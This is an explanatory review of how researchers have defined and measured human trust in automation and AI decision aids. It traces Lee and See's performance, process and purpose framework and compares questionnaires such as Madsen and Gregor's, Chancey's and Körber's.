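The people who judged the words were also all students or other members of a university. When Goillau and colleagues tested their own questionnaire on air traffic controllers, they found that the controllers saw trust as a yes-or-no matter, linked to whether they used a tool at all, and confidence as a matter of degree. People who think this way can use all seven points of a scale to answer "I am confident in the system", but may have only two possible answers to "I can trust the system".

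### Madsen and Gregor's five dimensions

Madsen and Gregor, who were interested in computers that give advice, defined trust as how far a user is confident in the recommendations, actions and decisions of an artificially intelligent decision aid and willing to act on them. EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review that accompanies the guide by Goillau and colleagues, quotes this definition. It combines an attitude, confidence, with an intention, willingness to act, although a person may be willing to act on advice she doubts.

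Madsen and Gregor first used the nominal group technique with experienced computer users, in which people write down their ideas alone, share them one at a time, and rank them after a discussion. This stops the most talkative person from deciding the result. They then compared the users' ideas with earlier theories and had judges sort items into categories. If several judges place an item in the category its writer intended, its meaning is probably clear. Finally, they ran a principal components analysis, which summarises many correlated answers with a few weighted totals and resembles exploratory factor analysis.

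Oduor (2006), in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, reports that this process reduced ten constructs to the five with the highest predictive validity. Each construct has five statements, 25 in total. The sample statements below use the wording in the *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"*.

| Dimension | What it covers | Sample statement |
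|---|---|---|
| Perceived reliability | Whether the system works properly and consistently | "The system analyzes problems consistently" |
| Perceived technical competence | Whether it has the knowledge and methods for the task | "The system uses appropriate methods to reach decisions" |
| Perceived understandability | Whether the user can follow what it does and knows how to use it | "It is easy to follow what the system does" |
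| Faith | Whether the user believes its advice without being able to check it | "When the system gives unusual advice I am confident that the advice is correct" |
| Personal attachment | Whether the user likes the system and would miss it | "I feel a sense of attachment to using the system" |

Reliability, competence and understandability are cognitive components of trust, because they are judgments about the system. Faith and personal attachment are affective components, which concern the user's feelings about it. The split and the definition both follow organisational researcher Daniel McAllister's work on trust between colleagues.

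Most of the dimensions have clear precedents in earlier work. Sheridan included reliability and understandability in his 1988 list of seven causes of trust. Technical competence goes back to Barber, and faith to a study of couples by Rempel and colleagues. Personal attachment is the exception, since neither Sheridan nor Muir asked operators whether they would miss the machine.

The shared names can have different meanings. Muir's question about faith asked operators to forecast whether a pump would cope with future conditions. Madsen and Gregor's faith statements are about believing advice that might be wrong, and one is about whether a user believes the system over her own judgment when she is unsure. Her response to that statement depends on her confidence in herself as well as on the system. So the milk plant experiments, in which faith usually predicted trust less well than dependability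 did, don't show that Madsen and Gregor's version of faith is unimportant.

Their version of understanding is also fairly undemanding. One statement is that the user knows how to use the system to make decisions, even though she may not know exactly how it works. According to Oduor, the designers assumed that users might know nothing about the underlying technology. A high score therefore means that the system feels easy to follow, and someone with a completely mistaken idea of how a chatbot produces its answers could score 5 out of 5.

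Agreement with the personal attachment statements may not reflect trust. A person may like a decision aid, and feel its loss, because it is quick, pleasant or familiar. She can also trust a system she dislikes, such as her tax software. Averaging all 25 statements into a single trust score treats attachment as part of trust. Researchers who disagree should leave that dimension out or report it separately.

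### How well the 25 statements had been tested

There was little evidence for the questionnaire when it appeared. Oduor gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, which is high, but 25 statements reach that value with an average correlation between them of only 0.39. The alpha also doesn't show that there are five dimensions or that they belong together.

*Human Computer trust*, a short catalogue entry from Aalto University, describes the affective components as the strongest indicators of trust and adds that no full validation had appeared. The first claim needs care because the faith statements, like Muir's question about dependability, are almost direct measures of whether the user trusts the system.

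Oduor's experiment offers some evidence that the dimensions respond to what a system does. Ninety students managed a simulated city with the help of a decision aid. After a practice session in which the aid was always right, some students received good suggestions about three-quarters of the time and others only a quarter of the time. They answered the questionnaire after practice and again halfway through the experiment. In the group with the poor aid, perceived reliability fell by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. This was a larger fall than in the other group, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.05). Oduor had replaced "system" with "decision aid" in every statement so that the students would not rate the whole game. This was a sensible precaution because Muir and Moray had found that people can trust one component of a plant and not another.

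The response format is less settled than the wording. According to a later comparison with the Jian scale, the original format had 12 points, from "Not at all" to "Very Much". Oduor used five, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". A mean of 4 is high on the five-point version and low on the 12-point version, so researchers need to report the number of options with any score they publish.

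### What each method could find

The Buffalo method was better at identifying the words people associate with trust than their reasons for trusting something. "Predictability", "competence", "faith" and "understandability" were among the 96 words that the 120 students rated, but none made the final 30 because none ranked among the ten words closest to trust in any context. This is probably because the students favoured words that mean almost the same as trust, whereas predictability, for example, is a reason to trust a pump.

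The Jian scale has no statement about understanding, which seriously limits what researchers can learn from it. The rail staff whom Balfe and colleagues studied trusted automation mainly when they understood it. A researcher who used the scale in their control room could have measured how much they trusted the system and missed the main reason. The closest statement is about familiarity, but a signaller can work with a system for years without understanding it.

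Madsen and Gregor's method has the opposite weakness. All 25 of their statements are favourable, and none mentions deception, harm or suspicion. Suppose a shopping assistant gives consistent and knowledgeable advice but favours products that earn its maker a commission. A user who suspects this could still rate it highly for reliability, competence and understandability. Her suspicion might lower her faith score, but so would a preference for making her own decisions. She could record the suspicion directly on the Jian scale. The lack of negative statements also makes people who tend to agree with everything appear to trust every system.

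The number of statements per quality also affects which scores are dependable. Jian and colleagues set out to build a scale with several dimensions, but they wrote only one statement for each cluster, so a low answer on security could be a chance error. Only the total, or separate totals for the positive and negative statements, combines enough answers to be dependable. Madsen and Gregor wrote five statements per dimension, more than the minimum of four that Schrum and colleagues recommend, so a researcher can report, for example, that people found a system competent but hard to follow.

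The two methods differ only in degree. The "empirical" list began with words from earlier questionnaires, and the team protected those words from removal in the first stage. The "theoretical" questionnaire began with ideas from computer users, who could have raised something that no theory contained. In both cases the researchers chose the wording of the final statements, and their choices shaped the result at least as much as the statistics did.

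The choice between the scales also depends on the machine. The Jian scale's statements are general enough for a pump, an autopilot or a chatbot. Madsen and Gregor's refer to advice, decisions and information that the user enters, which fits a chatbot but makes little sense for a pump. The Jian scale's twelve statements are quicker to answer and probably sufficient for a study of whether people trust one system more than another. Madsen and Gregor's longer questionnaire is more informative when people distrust an adviser for unknown reasons, ideally with a few added statements about deception and harm.

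Madsen and Gregor's separate dimensions were later easier to connect to Lee and See's framework than the Jian scale was. The 2017 Chancey scale uses three of them to measure performance, process and purpose.

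## 2004: Lee and See's framework

The two questionnaires from 2000 measure how much people trust a machine, but not whether they should. John Lee and Katrina See, engineers at the University of Iowa, addressed the second question in *Trust in Automation* (2004). The paper is a review that combines studies of operators, such as those in the pasteurisation plant, with research on trust between people, from management theory to neurology.

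### Misuse and disuse

The review opens with examples of people trusting automation too much or too little. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted their autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed the plane. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers they should have trusted more.

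Parasuraman and Riley had named both errors in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to miss its failures. Disuse is neglect or underuse, often because of false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of every 1,000, and the alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the other hours. The crew will hear about ten false alarms for each real one, and may start to ignore the alarm.

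Lee and See argue that misuse and disuse of automation depend partly on how well people's trust matches what the automation can do. They therefore advise engineers to design for "appropriate trust, not greater trust". A designer who raises an app's trust scores by giving it a warmer voice, without making it more accurate, has probably made misuse more likely.

Trust guides people when a machine is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation. It matters less in a stable workplace where people have a procedure to follow for everything.

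### From belief to behaviour

Earlier researchers had used the word "trust" for an expectation, for a willingness to act, and for the vulnerability that a person takes on by acting. To distinguish these meanings, Lee and See borrowed a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

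Suppose a woman has moved abroad and uses a translation app to write to her landlord. The table's last column lists the other influences that Lee and See place at each stage in their diagram.

| Stage | The woman and her app | Other influences |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The app translated her earlier letters accurately | Reputation, gossip, features of the interface |
| Attitude (trust) | She feels it will get her point across | Organisation, culture, predisposition to trust |
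| Intention | She plans to send its translation | Workload, effort, perceived risk, self-confidence, wish to explore |
| Behaviour (reliance) | She sends it | Lack of time, errors in setting up the system |

The last column shows why Lee and See define trust as the attitude. If trust meant reliance, a woman who wrote the letter herself because she spoke the language well would count as distrusting the app. Researchers would also confuse the effects of trust with those of confidence, workload or bad luck.

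The review cites evidence that self-confidence matters in this way. Errors in a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another study, students were more self-confident than pilots and less inclined to hand tasks to automation. That study is weaker evidence, because the pilots' greater familiarity with automation may explain the difference.

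Belief and attitude are harder to separate. For Lee and See, an attitude is an emotional evaluation of beliefs, so trust includes a feeling about the machine as well as a judgment of it. Yet they define trust as the attitude *that* an agent will help achieve one's goals, which sounds like a prediction, and therefore a belief. Questionnaire writers face the same difficulty, because an item such as "The app will get my point across" could express either a belief or an attitude.

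### Trust as a willingness to be vulnerable

The main rival definition came from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do something important, even if one can't monitor or control that party. Lee and See called this the most widely used and accepted definition, and noted that the article had 203 citations by April 2003.

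Vulnerability distinguishes trust from several similar concepts. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. The staff can predict the punishment, but this makes them less willing to speak up, so predictability alone isn't enough for trust. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but doesn't trust it, because the weather is not another party. The definition applies only to a party that seems to act with a will of its own, as a chatbot might but a pump hardly does.

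In their model, a person acts if her trust is greater than the risk she perceives in the situation. An employee might trust her manager enough to admit a small mistake but not a large one. Being willing to admit a mistake doesn't make her vulnerable until she actually does it.

In the chain from belief to behaviour, a willingness to act seems to be an intention, which comes one step after the attitude. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, argue that the two definitions describe parts of one process. A driver may say she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, which expresses an attitude, and then stay on her usual road, which expresses an intention. In between, she weighed what she expected from the system against the risk of doing without it. They suggest calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and reserving "trust" for the intention.

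This account explains why words and actions can conflict, but its new labels obscure a distinction. Lee and See place beliefs about a machine's qualities before trust, whereas Wisniewski and colleagues use "perceived trustworthiness" for the attitude that rests on those beliefs. The older definitions may also differ less than the contrast suggests. In Mayer and colleagues' model, people weigh trust against risk, so the trust comes first, and at one point Mayer and colleagues also call trust an attitude.

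The choice of definition affects the wording of a questionnaire. The item "I expect the app to get my meaning across" follows Lee and See's definition, while "I would let the app write to my landlord without checking the result" follows the one from Mayer and colleagues. A tenant facing eviction may agree with the first and reject the second.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into three bases and take the names from Lee and Moray's 1992 study of the pasteurisation plant. They match each basis to one of the qualities that Mayer and colleagues thought made a person trustworthy.

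| Basis | What it describes | Quality in a person | A reason to trust the translation app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the automation does | Ability | Its last ten letters were accurate |
| Process | How it works | Integrity | It reads the whole letter before translating, so it keeps track of who "she" is |
| Purpose | Why its designers made it | Benevolence | They built it for everyday letters |

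Performance is how well the automation achieves the user's goals, now and in the past, so it depends on the task. Even if an app translates menus perfectly, the woman has little reason to trust it with a lease. People's abilities are just as specific. For example, a brilliant analyst may be hopeless with customers.

Process concerns whether the automation's algorithms suit the situation. Here a person trusts the machine itself and not only its particular results. Lee and See expect people to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable of achieving their goals. Both conditions matter equally. If the woman learns that the app translates word by word, she understands it better but should trust it less. A questionnaire that counts every gain in understanding as a gain in trust would score her trust incorrectly.

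Purpose is the degree to which people use the automation as its designers intended. It can support trust only if the designers have made their intention known. A user who knows that an app was designed for everyday letters has reason to trust it with a note to her landlord but to hesitate before using it for a court summons.

The match with human qualities is good for performance but weaker for process and purpose. Mayer and colleagues define integrity as holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. An algorithm may behave consistently, but it has not accepted any principles. They define benevolence as wanting to do good to someone for reasons other than profit, and give the example of a mentor who is able and honest but has no attachment to a junior colleague. The colleague might take the mentor's advice but still hide her mistakes from him.

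Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions, but they argue that it embodies its designers' intentions and that people may attribute motives to machines anyway, especially machines that talk. However, designers can intend a use without having goodwill towards the user. A shopping assistant that favours products for the commission may be working as its designers intended. Its users could agree that they use it for its intended purpose but disagree that its makers care about their interests. Both statements would be reasonable items for a purpose scale, and they would produce opposite scores.

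Some evidence suggests that people can judge the bases separately. In Lee and Moray's 1992 study, participants rated their trust in a simulated plant separately for each basis. Changes in the plant's performance explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two, and the presence of a fault had its largest effect on the process rating. The framework predicts this pattern, but the study used only one plant and one rating per basis.

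### Inferring one basis from another

People seldom have all three kinds of information, so they use what they know to guess the rest. If the woman notices that the app keeps confusing "he" and "she" (performance), she might infer that it translates each sentence on its own (process), and therefore that its designers had signs and menus in mind (purpose). She could also reason from purpose to performance. If an advertisement describes the app as a tool for legal documents, she may assume that it keeps track of defined terms and expect it to handle her lease well.

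Trust suffers if these inferences fail. The woman may find that the lease is full of errors, which conflicts with what she inferred. The bases may also conflict with each other, as when a manager's actions contradict their stated intentions. Research on organisations has found this kind of conflict particularly damaging. Trust that rests on several bases should also be more resilient than trust that rests on one. If the woman knows only that the app's last ten letters were accurate, one bad letter undermines all her evidence. If she also knows how the app works, she may recognise the bad letter as an unusual case.

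Lee and See used this idea to explain why Muir and Moray had found that faith mattered first and predictability last. They proposed that the bases of trust are levels of abstraction, not stages that trust passes through in order. Muir and Moray's operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they had seen much of its performance, so they could base their trust only on its purpose. Operators who watched a machine for a week before anyone explained it would probably start from performance.

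The later replications, in which dependability was the best early predictor, don't refute this account. Almost no order of results could refute it unless the researchers also recorded what each operator knew at each point. The idea is plausible and useful for designers, but these experiments have not yet tested it rigorously.

### Terms that don't fit neatly

Lee and See sorted 51 terms from 14 works into the three bases to show that the bases cover earlier theories. The accounts by Barber, Rempel and Zuboff each include one term for each basis. Five of the other works include only terms similar to ability and motive, with none for process. Process was therefore the least established of the three in research on people.

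Some terms could fit more than one category. The text of the review lists predictability under performance, along with reliability and ability, but the summary table puts it under process where the term comes from Jennings's 1967 study of business executives. The difference may arise because calling a machine such as a pump predictable describes its record, while calling an executive predictable seems to describe a steady character.

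Lee and See also assign similar words to different bases. They put "consistency" from one work under process, and "reliability", from a work by the management researcher Aneil Mishra, under performance. Mayer and colleagues, however, had linked Mishra's reliability to integrity, which Lee and See equate with process.

Lee and See's review supports classifying a questionnaire item such as "The app behaves consistently" as either performance or process. Two designers could therefore follow the review faithfully and produce process scales with different content. A researcher comparing process scores from two questionnaires should read the items before drawing conclusions from the scale's name.

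### Reasoning, resemblance and feeling

The same information can affect trust by different routes. In the analytic route, a person reasons from evidence, as the woman would if she counted the app's errors and estimated the chance of another. Lee and See think this is a better description of how people should set their trust than of how they do. Even experts seldom calculate this way.

The analogical route relies on categories, rules and reputation. People trust an engineer they have never met because they trust the training and regulation behind the title. The woman may trust the app because it comes from a well-known company or because her neighbour recommends it. In one study, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect. This kind of trust can collapse in unusual situations, where the category is no longer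 a good guide to how the machine will behave.

Lee and See consider the affective, or emotional, route the most important. They suggest that feelings influence reasoning more than reasoning influences feelings. Their evidence includes a gambling experiment in which healthy participants showed physical signs of emotion before risky choices, and started to avoid those choices before they could identify them as risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex performed much worse, although their reasoning was intact. These results show that emotion helps people make decisions under uncertainty, but applying them to trust in a machine is an extrapolation.

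Studies of appearance provide more direct evidence. A research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of the author and less trustworthy with an informal one. More realistic images increased trust in a system that pointed out targets. A trust rating may therefore reflect a screen's design as well as the quality of the system behind it, and researchers can't separate the two from the rating alone.

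### The loop between trust and use

Trust affects whether people use a machine, and using it gives them evidence about whether to trust it. Suppose two neighbours install the translation app, and one trusts it very slightly more than the other. She tries it on a letter, finds that it works, and trusts it more. He writes his letters without it and so learns nothing about it. A month later their trust ratings may be far apart.

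The strength of this effect depends on what people can observe about the machine without relying on it. An operator who controls a pump by hand can't observe how the automatic controller would have performed. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's plant after the automation became more reliable. By contrast, a person can ignore a system that highlights possible targets and still notice whether it highlights the right ones.

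People also check a machine less when they trust it, so high trust can keep them from noticing evidence that the trust is misplaced. In several experiments, people who had other tasks missed failures in highly reliable automation, while people who only monitored it caught almost all of them. Ten minutes of manual control made participants much better at detecting failures afterwards.

Lee and Moray's analysis suggested that trust changes over time according to a first-order differential equation. A simple version is

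dT/dt = (C − T)/τ

where T is the person's trust, C is the level at which it would settle given how the machine now behaves, and τ is a time constant. Trust changes fastest just after the machine changes and then more and more slowly. Suppose an operator's trust is 80 out of 100 when a permanent fault lowers the settling level to 40, and τ is five trials. Her trust will be about 67 after two trials, 55 after five and 45 after ten.

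In Lee and Moray's 1994 study, a time-series equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in the operators' overall patterns of reliance. Reliance also affects trust. An operator who switches to manual control stops receiving evidence of how the automation performs, so her trust may stay the same even if someone repairs the fault.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the overall match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them is distrust, which may lead to disuse. They define resolution as how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

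Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular time. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode on its own merits. With high temporal specificity, the person's trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the machine's capability, including those caused by a change in the situation.

Suppose the translation app has three modes, and three users say how many times out of 100 they would expect it to be right in each mode.

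| Mode | How often the app is right | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 90% | 88 | 74 | 70 |
| Speech | 70% | 72 | 70 | 70 |
| Photographed handwriting | 50% | 50 | 66 | 70 |
| Average | 70% | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Ana's trust closely tracks the app's capability. Ben ranks the modes correctly, but his trust varies by only 8 points while the app's capability varies by 40, so his resolution is poor. Cara trusts every mode equally, so her trust has no functional specificity. She and Ben both trust typed text too little and handwriting too much. Ben might retype a typed letter that the app would have translated correctly, and then rely on its garbled translation of a handwritten one.

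A question about the app as a whole could hide these differences. If each user averaged their ratings of the three modes, all three users would answer 70, which is also the app's average accuracy, and they would appear equally well calibrated.

Good resolution doesn't guarantee good calibration either. A fourth user who answered 60, 40 and 20 would distinguish the modes perfectly but trust each one 30 points too little.

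A change in the app would reveal a user's temporal specificity. If an update cut the app's accuracy on handwriting from 50% to 30%, a user with high temporal specificity would lower her trust after a few bad translations. A user with low temporal specificity would go on trusting it just as much, perhaps for months. A researcher would have to ask both users about their trust more than once to tell them apart.

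Wisniewski and colleagues object that matching trust to capability isn't enough to make trust appropriate, because it leaves out risk. Ana knows that the app is correct about 90% of the time with typed text. That is good enough for a menu but not for the dose on a medicine bottle, and even with an accurate view of the app, she can make a bad decision if she misjudges the danger. Wisniewski and colleagues would instead compare the likely outcomes with and without the system, and call a decision appropriate if the person chose the better option.

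The objection is right about decisions. Lee and See label calibrated trust in their diagram as leading to appropriate use. This is too strong and conflicts with their view that trust guides reliance without determining it. But calibration is still useful for describing the attitude. If Ana takes the wrong dose, it helps to know whether she overestimated the app or underestimated the danger, since better information about the app would correct only the first mistake.

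### What the framework asks of a measure

A questionnaire that followed the framework closely would ask about trust separately from beliefs about the machine and use of it. It would also name the function and the goal. Mayer and colleagues similarly argue that asking "Do you trust them?" about people is incomplete without saying what they are trusted to do. Items on performance, process and purpose would help explain why trust was high or low. The researcher would repeat the questions as the machine or the situation changed, and would need an independent record of how well the machine worked.

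That last requirement is hard to meet. Lee and See recommend that designers evaluate trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity, but they give no formula for any of these and no common unit for trust and capability. The invented users' answers were easy to compare with the app's accuracy because both were in the same terms, but a 5 on a seven-point scale has no obvious equivalent in accuracy.

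The paper contains no questionnaire items, response format or scoring rule, and its references include neither Jian, Bisantz and Drury nor Madsen and Gregor. A study that cites Lee and See as the source of its trust scale may have taken the definition of trust or the three bases from them, but the statements its participants rated came from elsewhere.

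## 2014–2024: questionnaires built on the framework

*Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (Cui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists three earlier questionnaires based on Lee and See's framework, by Chien and colleagues (2014), Chancey and colleagues (2017), and Moritz Körber (2019). Chien's team and Körber started from large pools of statements and used people's answers to shorten them. Chancey's team took statements that Madsen and Gregor had published in 2000 and put them under new headings.

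### Madsen and Gregor's statements under new headings

Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, asked 88 people to rate an alarm system on performance, process and purpose during a simulated flight. They measured performance with Madsen and Gregor's statements on perceived reliability, process with those on perceived understandability, and purpose with those on faith. They dropped the other two dimensions, technical competence and personal attachment, and lightly reworded the statements they kept to suit their task.

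In *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) later adapted the questionnaire for a robot. One performance statement is "The robot reliably completes the task that is required of it", and one process statement is "I understand why the robot completed the task in that manner". For purpose, respondents rate their faith that the robot will complete the task when they are not sure it will.

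Respondents to the Chancey scale rate each statement on a 12-point scale from "not descriptive" to "very descriptive". Later researchers have used versions with 13 or 15 statements, so total scores from different studies may not be comparable.

The new headings had some basis in the framework. Lee and See treated faith, as described in Rempel's study of couples, as a form of purpose, and they expected people to trust automation whose algorithms they could understand. Dropping technical competence is harder to justify, because Lee and See's idea of performance includes ability. A translation app that produces the same clumsy sentences every day is consistent but not very good at translating. Cui and colleagues similarly object that reliability is only part of performance.

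Chancey and colleagues reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96 for performance, 0.91 for process and 0.93 for purpose. Values this high suggest that the statements within each subscale repeat one another. In four of the five performance statements in the robot version, the robot "always", "reliably", "consistently" or "adequately" does the task required of it, so someone who agrees with one has little reason to disagree with the others.

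The alpha for the whole questionnaire was 0.97. If each dimension had five statements, this alpha and those of the three dimensions imply an average correlation of about 0.74 between statements from the same dimension and about 0.66 between statements from different dimensions. The three scores therefore overlapped heavily. The design may have contributed, because every participant used one system that was 90% reliable and another that was 60% reliable, and the better system probably scored higher on all three dimensions. Chancey and colleagues published no factor analysis themselves, but a later one did separate the dimensions.

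### A harder task with the same alarm

Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) found some evidence that the scores for performance, process and purpose can change separately. Their participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a screen while watching four gauges that showed the state of two engines. An alarm system that was right 70% of the time helped them spot engine faults. When the target was harder to control, participants rated the alarm lower on performance and process, but not on purpose, although it was as reliable as before.

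The difference is probably due to attention. According to Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, participants looked at the monitoring task less often when the tracking was harder, so they may have formed a less accurate idea of what the alarm did. Sato's own experiment supports this. Harder tracking lowered performance ratings when participants had to treat all their tasks as equally important, but not when they had instructions to put tracking first. A performance rating therefore depends partly on how much of the machine's behaviour a person had time to notice. If staff on a busy hospital ward trusted an alarm less than staff on a quiet one, the hospital couldn't conclude that the busy ward had the worse alarm.

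The effect is not very stable, however. In a follow-up with 40 people, the experimenters told one group that poor performance would mean repeating the session. In the group without this warning, performance ratings averaged 42.8 with the harder task and 46.3 with the easier one, but the Bayes factor was 0.75, which slightly favours no difference. In the group with the warning, ratings were higher with the harder task (48.5) than with the easier one (45.2).

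The steady purpose ratings fit the framework, since a busier operator has learned nothing new about why the designers built the alarm. But finding no detectable change in these ratings doesn't show that they changed less than the other two scores. That would require comparing the changes directly. The result also doesn't show that the purpose statements measure purpose.

### Faith and the designer's purpose

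Lee and See use "purpose" to refer to the designer's intentions. But the purpose statements in the robot version are all about whether the robot will complete its task when the respondent has doubts or the robot behaves unusually, and none mentions a designer or a reason for building the machine.

The mismatch arises because "faith" changed meaning. In Rempel's study it was about a partner's motives, which are comparable to a designer's intentions. Madsen and Gregor's faith statements are only about the computer's advice, and a person can have this kind of faith in a calculator without any opinion about its makers.

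Zahedi and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this, although they designed it to test a mathematical model of trust. Online, 123 participants rated a robot after reading about it and again after watching a video of it at work. In the performance version, the robot either lifted a heavy block or failed to. In the purpose version, two people competed to stack blocks, and the robot's help guaranteed a win. The robot was instructed to help one of them, described as the participant's friend, and it helped either the friend or the rival.

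Purpose ratings fell by 1.31 standard deviations for the robot that couldn't lift the block, although nobody had reason to doubt what it was for. They fell by only 0.27 standard deviations for the robot that helped the rival, and that drop was not statistically significant. If the purpose statements measured purpose, the robot that helped the rival should have had the largest drop. Similarly, in the videos in which the robot succeeded, purpose ratings rose by 0.90 for lifting the block and 0.56 for helping the friend.

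The wording probably explains this. The robot that helped the rival showed that it could stack blocks, so a participant could be confident that it would complete future tasks and still think it was on the wrong side. The groups had only 18 to 21 people each, and helping the wrong person in a game between strangers is a mild betrayal. After the video, people who saw the robot help the friend also gave higher purpose ratings than those who saw it help the rival. But they gave higher performance and process ratings too, which suggests a general change of opinion about the robot.

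The process statements worked better. In one video, a robot had to put a purple block in a bowl and moved two red blocks out of the way first, although another purple block was within easy reach. Performance ratings rose by 1.21 standard deviations because the robot finished the job, while process ratings barely changed. Zahedi and colleagues still wanted different process statements, because watching any video of a robot makes its method clearer, even when the method is bad.

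Cui and colleagues found a similar problem with purpose when they wrote their own questionnaire in Chinese. They began with 21 statements, seven for each basis, rated on a seven-point scale, with separate statements about the designer's intent, faith and benevolence. In a sample of 326 adults who had never used a highly automated car, the faith and benevolence statements formed one factor, and the two statements about the designer's intent joined the performance and process statements in the other. The designer's intent seems to be another fact about the machine, like how it works and performs, while faith requires going beyond those facts.

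The grouping may be partly due to sentence form. Four of the five faith and benevolence statements begin with "Even if" or "When I'm not sure", and people may answer such statements similarly because they all describe trust despite doubt. Nearly all the purpose statements in the robot version of the Chancey scale have the same form. A fairer test would also put the statements about designers in this form, for example "Even if the system makes a mistake, I believe its designers meant well".

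The final Chinese questionnaire has 14 statements for products people haven't used and 11 for products they have. Cui and colleagues found two factors before use and three after it, and suggest that the structure of trust differs between the two stages. This is uncertain because the same 300 people in that analysis rated a different product at each stage, a partly automated car before use and phone navigation after use.

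The third factor also barely met the team's cutoff. Its eigenvalue was 1.06, and the team kept factors with eigenvalues above 1, which account for more variation than one average statement does. The factor didn't quite match the framework either, because it grouped a statement about understanding the system's design with faith and benevolence. The process score after use had an alpha of only 0.62, and its correlation with a retest 32 days later was 0.55.

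### Chien's and Körber's questionnaires

Chien and colleagues wanted a questionnaire that would work in several cultures. They started with 110 statements, kept 59 after an exploratory factor analysis, and found three factors. Performance expectancy is the belief that a system will help a person do a job better. Process transparency concerns how a system's apparent transparency affects the difficulties people have in using it. Purpose influence is a person's knowledge of what the system is supposed to do.

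The names follow Lee and See, but the contents don't always match their definitions. Cui and colleagues note that performance expectancy covers something like ability but leaves out reliability and predictability. They also question a process statement about being satisfied with the information a system provides. A user could be satisfied with a weather app's forecasts without knowing how it produces them. Purpose influence, by contrast, is closer to Lee and See's definition than anything in the Chancey scale.

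A questionnaire for several cultures also needs measurement invariance, meaning that it works the same way in each group. Suppose Taiwanese and American drivers trust a car equally, but the Chinese word for "rely" sounds more like dependence than the English one does. The Taiwanese drivers would score lower on that statement, and a researcher might mistake a translation problem for a cultural difference. To rule this out, the researcher would have to check that each statement relates to its factor in the same way in both countries, because finding three factors in the combined answers would not be enough.

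Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire draws on Mayer and colleagues as well as Lee and See. It has 19 statements, which people answer on a five-point scale of agreement, in six subscales. Three of these correspond to the bases of trust:

- Reliability/Competence corresponds to performance.
- Understandability/Predictability corresponds to process.
- Intention of Developers corresponds to purpose. One of its two statements is "The developers take my well-being seriously".

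The other three subscales are Familiarity, Propensity to Trust and Trust in Automation, which includes the statement "I trust the system". In Körber's model, beliefs about the system and its developers lead to trust, while familiarity and propensity affect how strongly those beliefs do so. Unlike the Jian scale, the questionnaire therefore doesn't count familiarity as trust.

The subscale about developers is also a better measure of benevolence than Madsen and Gregor's statements about faith, because users who suspect the developers' motives can say so directly. But the subscale has only two statements, and many users know nothing about the developers, so some may rate the company's reputation instead.

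Körber began with 57 statements and removed 40 after a first online study, partly because some were too similar or too hard to agree with. He also merged the subscales for understandability and predictability into one score, though the two don't always go together. A driver may know that her car always brakes late at junctions without knowing why, and someone may understand how a chatbot chooses its words without being able to predict its next answer, which may differ from its last.

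A second online study supported the six subscales, and the reliability coefficients were good to excellent. Participants gave an unreliable automated driving system lower trust ratings than a reliable one. In a driving simulator, the ratings predicted how much people relied on the automation and how closely they watched it.

However, the sample was small. Cui and colleagues report 58 people, only about three for each of the 17 statements left after the first study. The HRI Scale Database's entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) reports that two more statements were added to the questionnaire after the whole analysis, so the published tests don't cover them. Its reviewers also found no second test of the factor structure. Körber himself described the evidence as preliminary and expected that the model might need revision.

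### Two questionnaires with other roots

Two other questionnaires cover some of the same ground without following the three bases. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, reviewed earlier questionnaires and assembled a short one from them for explainable AI, meaning systems that give people reasons for their outputs. One of the questionnaires it reviewed came from a 2009 study by Wang and colleagues of an aid that distinguishes soldiers from terrorists. Wang's team had adapted the Jian scale and added two statements, one about trusting the blue lights that marked soldiers and one about trusting the red lights that marked terrorists. These statements separate trust in the two functions, as Lee and See would have wanted, but they apply only to that aid.

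Hoffman's eight statements are more general. They cover confidence in the system, its predictability, reliability and speed, whether it is safe to rely on, wariness of it, whether it does better than a novice, and whether the person likes using it. The statement about wariness is almost identical to one in the Jian scale, and the one about liking resembles the personal attachment part of Madsen and Gregor's scale.

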